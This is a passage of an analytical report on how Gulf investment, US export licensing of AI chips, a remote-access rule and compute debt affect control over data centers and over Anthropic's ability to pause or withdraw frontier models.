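The opposing argument is that passive investors get very little control. A limited partner in a BlackRock fund can't enter a data center, replace its managers or choose its customers. Blocking that partner would mostly change who supplied the money, perhaps at a higher price. Even a co-investor faces an American majority on the board, and Aligned's new owners have promised to preserve its "operational independence". The UAE would also risk losing its access to American chips if it misused such a stake, and that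 access is probably worth more to it than anything it could learn from Aligned.

This argument works well for Temasek, whose role in AIP looks passive, but less well for MGX, which helped found AIP, supplies its vice chairman and bought part of Aligned in its own name. MGX may not control Aligned, but it is too involved to count as a passive investor. CFIUS has good reason to look closely at stakes like MGX's. The clearest weakness in its rules is that a board seat at an ordinary data center company might not be enough to allow a review.

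An anchor investor can also have influence that doesn't appear in any contract. AIP plans to raise $30 billion of equity and keep buying. Warner (2026) reports in *MGX looks for data center assets in the Asia Pacific* that AIP and the Australian firm IFM Investors were in exclusive talks in September 2026 to buy data centers in Australia, Japan and Malaysia from Blue Owl's Stack Infrastructure for up to $25 billion. A manager with plans that large will want its biggest investors to contribute again. If Kuwait or Temasek disliked a project, the manager would probably listen, even though neither fund had a vote. Their objections could affect where the next campus goes or who rents it. The fund exemption mostly tests formal rights and access, so a limited partner could have this influence and still count as passive.

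## Gulf campuses and the American licenses for their chips

Abu Dhabi's investors own parts of American data centers, and Abu Dhabi is also building a very large campus at home. An Emirati company leads that project, but it wants American chips. The US government decides who can receive those chips, so it has a say over machines it hasn't paid for and won't own.

### What exists in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States, with 5 GW planned. G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found MGX, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX and controls G42.

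The first section of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that will cost about $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42's partners on the campus are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. They have published much less about ownership than Meta has about Hyperion, so parts of this table are inferences.

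| Layer | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Probably an Abu Dhabi state body or a G42 company | Inference |
| Buildings | Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company | Khazna built the first two and presumably owns them |
| Chips | G42, Oracle or another approved company | American rules allow any of them to receive chips |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | The partners' 2025 plan |
| Use | OpenAI, and Emirati agencies and businesses | Statements by the partners |

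Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models. That suggests the site will mostly run models for users, though OpenAI could presumably train on it too.

Very little of this is running. By early December 2026, Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of computing capacity, 4% of the planned total. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before regular use. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its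 biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the American licensing system for AI chips. An exporter that needs a license has to identify who will receive the chips (the ultimate consignee) and who will use them (the end users). The bureau can refuse the license, approve it for a limited number of chips or attach conditions.

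The restrictions still apply after the chips are sold. The new owner may also need a license to send them to another country or transfer them to another company in the same country. A lender that seized chips in Abu Dhabi might therefore be unable to sell them to the highest bidder, which makes them weaker collateral than the same chips in Texas.

The bureau can turn down the next shipment at any time, without waiting for a default as a lender must. It has less power over chips that have already arrived, because it can't easily take them back. But a data center needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so its owner has to keep Washington's approval.

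### From the 2025 agreement to license-free chips

Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE would be able to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In exchange, it promised to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

The first large approval for G42 took another six months. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that American officials disagreed about licensing companies like G42, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi company backed by the state fund PIF, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips.

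That wasn't many chips for a site of this size. If each GB300 needs about 2 kW, including its share of the networking, 35,000 of them would use about 70 MW. G42 could have put all of them in the first two buildings and still left those buildings about two-thirds empty. The full 1 GW cluster would need around 500,000 chips.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not spell out. G42 said in an announcement carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, that it would run the chips under its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, also promised to keep matching in the United States what G42 builds in the UAE. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) supports Gulf exports but calls for the department to publish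 its requirements. Publishing them would also help skeptics, since outsiders can't currently tell whether the conditions are strict.

In February 2026, G42 installed monitoring in its data centers to American specifications, The Next Web reports. After the American and UAE governments met in March, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and acknowledged that G42's compliance system was operating. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) adds that G42 and its American partners were exploring a "common operating picture" as another mechanism.

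The biggest change came on July 10, when the bureau let approved organizations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a license. The table uses the rule's text in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No | Excludes state-owned corporations and contractors |
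| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | Approval expires on April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | None specific to them |
| MGX | Yes | The bureau intends to review applications favorably |
| Any other company | Yes | Can ask to join the list, with a decision due in 30 days |

Anthropic isn't on the list, but it could presumably rent capacity in the UAE from Amazon or Google, which are on it. The only Emirati companies listed are G42 and Core42, according to the law firm Steptoe. Exporters must check that the ultimate consignee and every end user have approval, not just the buyer, according to Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*. They also expect listed companies to face fewer mandatory CFIUS filings when they invest in American businesses, so the chip rule could make it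 easier for G42 to buy American assets.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Its entries for G42 and Core42 contain no security conditions, though the agreement between the two governments may still impose some. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change leaves no room for debate within the administration over licenses for companies like G42. License-free treatment is convenient for G42, but it removes the step at which an official could review a particular shipment and object to it.

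The expiry date gives Washington some of that power back. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. The rule doesn't define the phrase. Bloomberg reported that by September 2026, G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Such a sale would mean that American licensing had changed who owns the campus.

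### Humain and its outside investors

Humain plans more than 6 GW of data centers in Saudi Arabia. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* reports plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips, but Humain's November 2025 license covers less than 6% of that number. AMD has also committed chips that could need up to 1 GW by 2030, and Qualcomm and Cisco are partners.

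Humain's first announced customer was xAI, for a data center of roughly 500 MW. At 2 kilowatts per chip, that site could power about 250,000 GB300s, roughly seven times Humain's allowance.

Saudi Arabia didn't receive the UAE's new status in July, so Humain still needs licenses. A site's location can therefore matter as much as the customer. xAI can receive chips in Abu Dhabi without a license, but chips for its Saudi data center would probably need one.

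In September 2026, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). If that money were equity and covered a fifth of the cost, as at the hypothetical $10 billion site, it would support $12.5 billion of construction. At the cost per megawatt of Abilene's first buildings, $12.5 billion would pay for about 760 MW of capacity, excluding chips, or roughly an eighth of Humain's plan.

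A foreign fund that bought into one of Humain's data centers would also want assurance that the chips will arrive, which only the US government can give. PIF can wait for a license more easily than a lender expecting interest payments can.

### Whether Gulf money bought looser rules

The main evidence for this view is the order of events. The table lists what each side offered or decided in each period.

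| Period | From the Gulf | From Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | An Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, and a pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States | CFIUS approval of G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chip company |
| May 2025 | Promises to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites | A preliminary agreement on hundreds of thousands of chips |
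| October and November 2025 | MGX and its partners' agreement to buy Aligned, and G42's promise to match its Emirati construction | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain |
| February to July 2026 | New monitoring at G42 and help in the war with Iran | License-free chips for approved recipients in the UAE |

The UAE promised investment in exchange for chips, and the July rule lists more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment among its reasons. Freifeld notes that the bureau also put the UAE in a new export group, where it is the only country that doesn't belong to the multilateral export control agreements.

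Critics suspect that payments to World Liberty, the president's family business, also mattered. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee list policies that favored the UAE after its investment in World Liberty, starting with the Cerebras approval. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that Sheikh Tahnoon secretly bought 49% of the company. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency to make a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. These deals create an obvious conflict of interest, but their timing doesn't prove that they changed any decision, because the UAE was offering so much else at the same time.

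Saudi Arabia is a rough comparison. It has also promised very large investments in the United States, and Humain got the same number of chips as G42 in November 2025. But only the UAE got license-free treatment in July 2026, so investment pledges alone don't explain the difference. The UAE had "played a key role" in the American campaign against Iran, according to the rule, and G42 had already built the compliance system that American officials praised. The crypto investment could also explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't clear the administration.

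Another argument for the exports is strategic and doesn't depend on Gulf money. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States has to add computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China, and that the Gulf is the main place to do it. An official who believed this might have approved the chips without any pledges, though perhaps more slowly or on stricter terms.

### What the licenses let Washington control

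G42 has made substantial concessions to get American technology. In 2024 it removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. It has since set up the monitoring that American officials specified, and it is now considering giving up majority ownership. The Next Web observes that each concession has secured a permission that expires. The American government has gained more influence over G42 than any lender in the earlier cases gained over a borrower that was still making its payments.

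The weakness of this kind of control is that it relies on information from a company and a government that want more chips. If G42 secretly let a Chinese company use its chips, American officials would have to detect it through the monitoring, G42's reports or their own intelligence. They could then block future shipments, but the Chinese company might already have trained a model.

Washington also has reasons not to use its power. Withdrawing G42's approval would hurt American companies that sell to the campus or plan to use it, and would anger a military ally. OpenAI is in an especially awkward position because it hopes to use the campus and may raise money from the same region. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds were discussing a role in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

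The evidence for American control looks stronger than the evidence that the Gulf escaped it through its investments. Emirati money helped open the market, but after a pledge of $1.4 trillion, G42's approval still lasts only nine months. The July rule moved some power to the UAE, and Washington's position would weaken a lot if it made G42's approval permanent without firm conditions.

The control is also narrow. The published terms cover who receives the chips, how the owner protects them and whether Chinese companies benefit, but not how OpenAI or another lab tests a model before running it in Abu Dhabi. The US government could in principle add a testing requirement to a future license, which would be easier than persuading dozens of lenders to add one to their contracts.

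### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet did not count as an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, the bureau (2026) reminded exporters that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company requires a license wherever that company is located, but the company could avoid this requirement by renting chips that someone else owned.

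A rule in force since November 19 closes much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as remote computing through data centers in third countries. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

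The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's published speeds, an H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 200 GB300s, which fit in three racks. For a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's, this nearly bans large Chinese customers without a license.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts data centers together if they share work over a network. For example, suppose an operator rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company at one site, which comes to 7.9 million units. Adding 300 at a linked site brings the total to 12.6 million, which crosses the threshold.

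Owners and operators now have several jobs to do:

- Find out who ultimately owns each customer.
- Track how much computing power those customers use across linked sites.
- Get a license before transferring chips, or changing their use, in a way that would cross the threshold.
- Apply for a license for existing services, which they must obtain by about February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

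The third duty matters for financing because it can apply to a later owner that had no part in the original export. If a lender took over chips abroad and passed them to an operator with large Chinese customers, the lender might need a license, even if the original borrower had always followed the rules. A special purpose vehicle that leases chips to a foreign operator will probably want the lease to forbid such customers. A landlord that owns only the building is less directly exposed, but it could lose rent if its tenant can no longer get chips.

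G42's license-free status doesn't exempt it from the new rule, because the July rule left separate restrictions on end uses in place and the new rule is one of those. G42 can therefore receive any number of chips for approved users, but would need a license to rent even a few racks of them to a Chinese company.

The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American companies. Malaysia was already advising its data center operators to stop serving seven companies on American blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

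The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so some details could change. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important questions. The firm also thinks the bureau's statements about whether earlier Chinese rentals were legal could be challenged. A data center owner that relied on the 2009 decision would have good reason to object if the government treated its old contracts as violations.

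### War damage and the redesigned campus

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

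In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. An American partner can reassure lenders and licensing officials, but American links also make a site a more likely target in this war.

Emirati officials have reconsidered the plan to put all 5 GW on a single 10-square-mile campus. Sources told Reuters that officials will probably spread later phases across the country while mostly keeping the first phase where it is. They are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned, with the details under continuous review.

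Spreading out the sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own power supply, cooling and protection. It could also make the project less useful for training the largest models, which is easier when the chips are close together. Distance matters much less when running finished models for users, so the change might matter little if that was the project's main purpose.

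Reuters couldn't determine how much the redesign would add to the cost or how long it would delay the later phases. Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war damage, so an outside lender would want separate war cover or a government's promise to pay. If a $30 billion cluster were insured for its full value, each percentage point of the premium rate would add $300 million a year. G42 may be able to carry some of this risk itself because of its ties to Abu Dhabi's government, while Humain is asking outside investors to share it.

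The war hasn't stopped either project. State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers, and Humain says it is on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. Humain's fundraising will be a better test of investors' confidence than construction that Gulf states pay for themselves. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for countries that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

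If an attack destroyed the chips in Abu Dhabi, their owner and its insurers would bear the financial loss, not the US government. G42 would need US approval as well as money to replace the chips, and it would have to apply again if its existing approval had lapsed by then.

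## Whether financial commitments limit safety decisions: the case of Anthropic

Gulf state funds invest in frontier labs as well as data centers. In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would enrich "dictators". He also explained how an investor with no formal control might still influence a lab. WIRED obtained the message, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

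### The memo on Gulf money

Amodei's reason for taking the money was that he thought it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without access to Middle Eastern capital, which he estimated at $100 billion or more. Rivals were already closer to Gulf investors. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) notes that several AI executives had joined President Trump's tour of the region that May, but nobody from Anthropic had.

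The decision reversed an earlier position. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds, although an Emirati firm later bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, which had owned about 8% of the company. Amodei had also argued in an essay that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

To limit the investors' leverage, he proposed that their stakes be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". He doubted that this would be enough, because a company wants to stay on good terms with an investor that might contribute to its next funding round, which gives the investor "some soft power" whatever the terms of its contract. He also worried that the company might find it hard to raise the largest sums without agreeing to other demands.

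Amodei would have preferred that no lab take the money. He called the competition for it a "race to the bottom", but thought staying out alone would put Anthropic at too great a disadvantage. The company now makes much the same argument about slowing down AI development.

### What Qatar and Abu Dhabi own

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which manages more than $580 billion, first invested in Anthropic two months after the memo. MGX, the Abu Dhabi firm that bought into Aligned, became a larger backer in 2026. The table combines reports from Zawya with *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026).

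| Sale of shares | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | QIA and MGX, which co-led the round |
| Series H, 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | QIA and MGX |
| Public offering, November 2026 | About $81 billion | About $1.75 trillion after one day | MGX |

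The last row's amount and valuation come from the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Singapore's state investor GIC also took part in Series F and co-led Series H.

Anthropic (2025) listed QIA among the significant investors in its Series F, but the size of QIA's stake was not public, according to bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025). MGX's stake is easier to estimate because MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading. Its shares would be worth about $20 billion, or 1.1% of the company, if it had paid almost nothing for them, and nearly $50 billion, or just under 3%, if it had paid the Series H price for all of them. The true figure is probably between these estimates, unless MGX bought very heavily in the public offering.

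A stake of that size is unlikely to give MGX more than about 2% of the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives one vote to each Class A share, the only class on sale in the offering. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights but normally no vote. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, whatever the other shareholders do.

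On paper, the investments look as "purely financial" as Amodei wanted. His worry about future rounds is harder to dismiss, since both funds invested repeatedly as Anthropic's need for money grew. The public offering should weaken this kind of influence, because Anthropic can now sell shares to many other investors. MGX also backs rival labs, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone.

### The commitments in the S-1

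Anthropic's lenders and suppliers have claims on the company that don't depend on votes, and Anthropic disclosed them in its S-1, the registration statement for its share offering. OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth slightly more, $730.4 billion compared with Anthropic's $671.5 billion (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). But OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and most of its cancellation terms are unknown.

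Anthropic's first public version, from October 26, left the total blank, so readers had to add up the parts. Mowshowitz calculated about $800 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, put it at up to $750 billion. A week later the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, which included agreements signed after September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the $900.9 billion total from the November 10 amendment, along with the dates. The monthly averages below use those figures.

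| Period | Commitments | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $9.8 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

The largest monthly payments therefore start in late 2027. For comparison, Anthropic spent $3.3 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

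Anthropic can't reduce most of the early payments by using less compute. It must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The money is due only as the suppliers deliver that capacity, so a late data center also delays payment (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic can end each contract if the supplier doesn't fix a serious breach, and can drop some parts of the Microsoft deal if they arrive late (AIStockWire). Anthropic's decision to stop training a model would meet none of these conditions.

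Anthropic also has $161.2 billion in chip leases with Broadcom, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Very little of the cancelable or conditional spending falls due before October 2027.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. At the end of June, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

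At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in, and that it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. That leaves some room for revenue to fall short of expectations, but a deliberate pause could push it below even that scenario.

### Whether Anthropic would pause alone

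Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models became too powerful for its safety measures. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety goals, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The title suggests that money was the reason, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition, telling Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense.

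The dates mostly support Kaplan. The change came before Anthropic's largest chip debts, so those debts can't have forced it. Anthropic's $42 billion note agreement with Broadcom took effect on March 31, and the first chip lease under Broadcom's financing platform followed in June. Finance may still have played some part, because Anthropic already had large cloud bills and was negotiating for more compute.

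Anthropic submitted a draft registration statement on June 1, 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). Later that month, it argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, R&D World reports. Mowshowitz reads the public version of the statement as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but the rest of its proposal depends on other labs doing the same. It also warned investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research.

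That warning matters because Anthropic may soon reach one of its own safety thresholds. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in its November 2 amendment that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reaching the threshold would trigger extra safety rules, but not an automatic pause.

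### How the share structure protects a decision

If Anthropic did decide to pause, its outside shareholders could do little to stop it. Three features of the company protect the decision:

- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.
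- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board through its Class T shares.
- A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Suppose every outside shareholder wanted Anthropic to release a model that the board considered unsafe. Together they would have 49.9% of the general votes, so they couldn't win a vote against the founders or replace most of the directors. They would probably also struggle to win a lawsuit, because the law allows the board to give up some profit for the company's public purpose. They could sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money later.

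Mowshowitz argues that the Trust looks more like a general governance body than one focused on AI safety, and that the founders can overrule it with the support of employees, who will hold a special class of voting shares. This makes the founders' judgment more important than the Trust's, but it does not give outside shareholders control.

None of this protects Anthropic from its creditors, because their power comes from contracts, not shares. If the board paused training, even for an excellent reason, the SPV that owns the June racks could still demand payment, and so could Google and Amazon. A missed payment could make a large part of the chip leases due at once. In a bankruptcy, a court could approve a plan that cancels the existing shares, including those that give the Trust and the founders control.

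Google, an investor in Anthropic, also has some of a creditor's power. It can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, as Rijo found in the contracts filed with the S-1. The targets are secret. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a target, Google might not have to pay, even if it had no vote on whether to release the model.

### How long the cash would last

How long could Anthropic afford a pause? A simple estimate is:

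months affordable = available cash / (fixed payments + other costs − continuing revenue)

The estimate uses these figures:

- **Cash:** $210 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account, and the public offering brought in roughly $79 billion more before fees. This excludes a separate $26 billion share placement.
- **Fixed payments:** $5.9 billion a month for the first year and $9.8 billion after that, treating every commitment as fixed.
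- **Other costs:** $1.9 billion a month. This is what remains of Anthropic's third-quarter costs after subtracting compute and a $2.0 billion donation charge that required no cash.
- **Revenue before the pause:** $5.7 billion a month, the third-quarter average.

If its revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have a shortfall even without a pause. Its costs would be $7.8 billion a month in the first year, 38% more than its revenue in the third quarter. From October 2027 they would rise to $11.7 billion a month, about twice that revenue.

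The table shows three decisions, with invented but plausible effects on revenue. Each pause starts in October 2026 so that the first year matches the filing's.

| Decision | Effect on revenue | Monthly shortfall, first year | Monthly shortfall, later | Months until cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt training | None | $2.1 billion | $6.0 billion | 43 |
| Halt training | Halves after a year | $2.1 billion | $8.9 billion | 33 |
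| Halt training and sublet idle chips | Halves after a year | $0.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 40 |
| Delay a release | Falls by a fifth | $3.2 billion | $7.1 billion | 36 |
| Withdraw the best model | Falls by a third | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion | 33 |
| Withdraw every model | Falls to zero | $7.8 billion | $11.7 billion | 22 |

**Halting training** costs little at first, because customers keep using the existing models. The damage comes later, when rivals release better ones. Halting training also leaves many chips idle. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, or about $9.0 billion. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, so research probably used around 70% of the compute. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research compute, but that is more than Zinner's total and may include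 other research costs.)

The third row assumes that Anthropic sublets half of its idle chips for 80% of what they cost, which brings in $1.6 billion a month. Anthropic might get a better price while compute is scarce. But its contracts may restrict subletting, and a commitment to buy cloud services is probably harder to transfer than leased chips.

Delaying a release wouldn't free up chips, because Anthropic would presumably be using them to test or improve the model. A six-month delay that cut revenue by a fifth would cost $6.8 billion, about 3% of the available cash. The loss could be larger if big customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, or if Anthropic missed one of Google's revenue targets.

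Withdrawing a model from customers would immediately cost Anthropic money. The loss would be smaller if customers accepted an older model, and much larger if they built their products around a competitor's. Anthropic could use the chips that served the model for research, but would still have to pay for them.

Anthropic could lengthen these periods by canceling some later commitments. If half of the $213.8 billion that is cancelable or conditional falls before the end of 2030, and Anthropic could cancel all of that half, it would save about $2.7 billion a month from October 2027. It could also cut staff and other costs, or pay rent with Broadcom's notes. Rijo reports that the notes can be used only for rent, not as cash, and that those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. The full $42 billion in notes would lengthen the period in the last row by at most four months,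 provided Anthropic could still draw on it.

Other factors could make these periods much shorter. A company worries about default before it runs out of cash, and suppliers might ask for more collateral long before then. Some of the cash may already be restricted. Without the money from the public offering, Anthropic could have gone about 15 months with no revenue instead of 22.

The fixed payments don't prevent a pause of a few months. Anthropic could withdraw every model for half a year and spend less than a quarter of its cash. A pause of two or three years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would need much higher revenue than it has now to keep making the payments. Each new long-term commitment also makes a future pause more expensive, even if the company can easily afford one today.

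Subletting would also create a safety problem. The most likely tenants for a large block of AI chips are rival labs, so Anthropic could end up slowing its own research while speeding up theirs. If all the labs paused together, revenue would hold up well because customers would have nowhere better to go, but subletting would bring in little because few companies would want the idle chips. Anthropic could lose more revenue to rivals by pausing alone than it could earn from subletting, so on these figures a shared pause still looks cheaper.

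### Three weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic briefly withdrew its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 because of a US government order. The order, which it received on June 12, required it to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the only way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone.

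The government gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the bypass exposed only minor security flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's older models stayed available. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and that access began to return on July 1.

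| | What happened |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion in the quarter that included most of the withdrawal, and $17.0 billion in the next |
| Profit | Operating profit of $974 million, then an operating loss of $567 million |
| Payments | No public report of a missed payment |
| Chip loans | The June financing went ahead, and lenders agreed to a larger one in October |
| Share offering | Draft filed on June 1, trading began on November 19 |

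These results suggest the withdrawal did little financial damage. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on short-term compute and the donation charge. Even if the two models had supplied a third of its revenue, 18 days without them would have cost about $0.8 billion at the second quarter's average revenue. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Anthropic had launched the models only three days before the order and most customers hadn't had time to depend on them.

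The timing also limits what we can learn about lenders from the case. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes how Apollo and Blackstone were still finding buyers in early June for the debt behind Anthropic's first chip lease. Broadcom announced the deal on June 9, so the main negotiations were over when the order arrived. But the lenders still had most of the money to pay out, and there is no public report that they tried to stop. In October, lenders accepted far more debt without Broadcom's support, so they evidently didn't think the government's ability to shut down Anthropic's models made the company too risky.

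Lenders might react differently to a voluntary withdrawal. A government order leaves a borrower no choice, and lenders could see that Anthropic was trying to get it lifted. If Anthropic withdrew a profitable model on its own judgment, they would have to consider whether it might do so again, and for how long. The June case also provides very little evidence about halting training, which the order didn't require.

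Still, the episode is the best available evidence that a frontier lab can take its newest models off the market for a few weeks without a financial crisis. The government's order also affected deployment more directly than any power a lender is known to have, because it took both models away from every customer in an afternoon.

### Conditions that banks attach to other projects

The lenders could in theory use their contracts to ask for safer conduct. Banks already do something similar with dams, mines and pipelines under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that a group of banks launched in 2003. Banks that adopt it agree not to finance a large project unless the borrower meets certain environmental and social conditions. The standard covers project finance for projects costing at least $10 million, and some other loans tied to a particular project.

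The process starts before the loan:

1. The bank sorts the project by risk. Category A projects could do serious or irreversible harm, Category B projects could do limited harm, and Category C projects little or none.
2. The borrower of a Category A or B project assesses the risks and writes a plan to manage them. Category A projects also need a review by an independent expert.
3. The borrower consults the people affected and, for the riskier projects, sets up a way for them to complain.
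4. The loan contract includes covenants to follow the plan, obey local law and report regularly.
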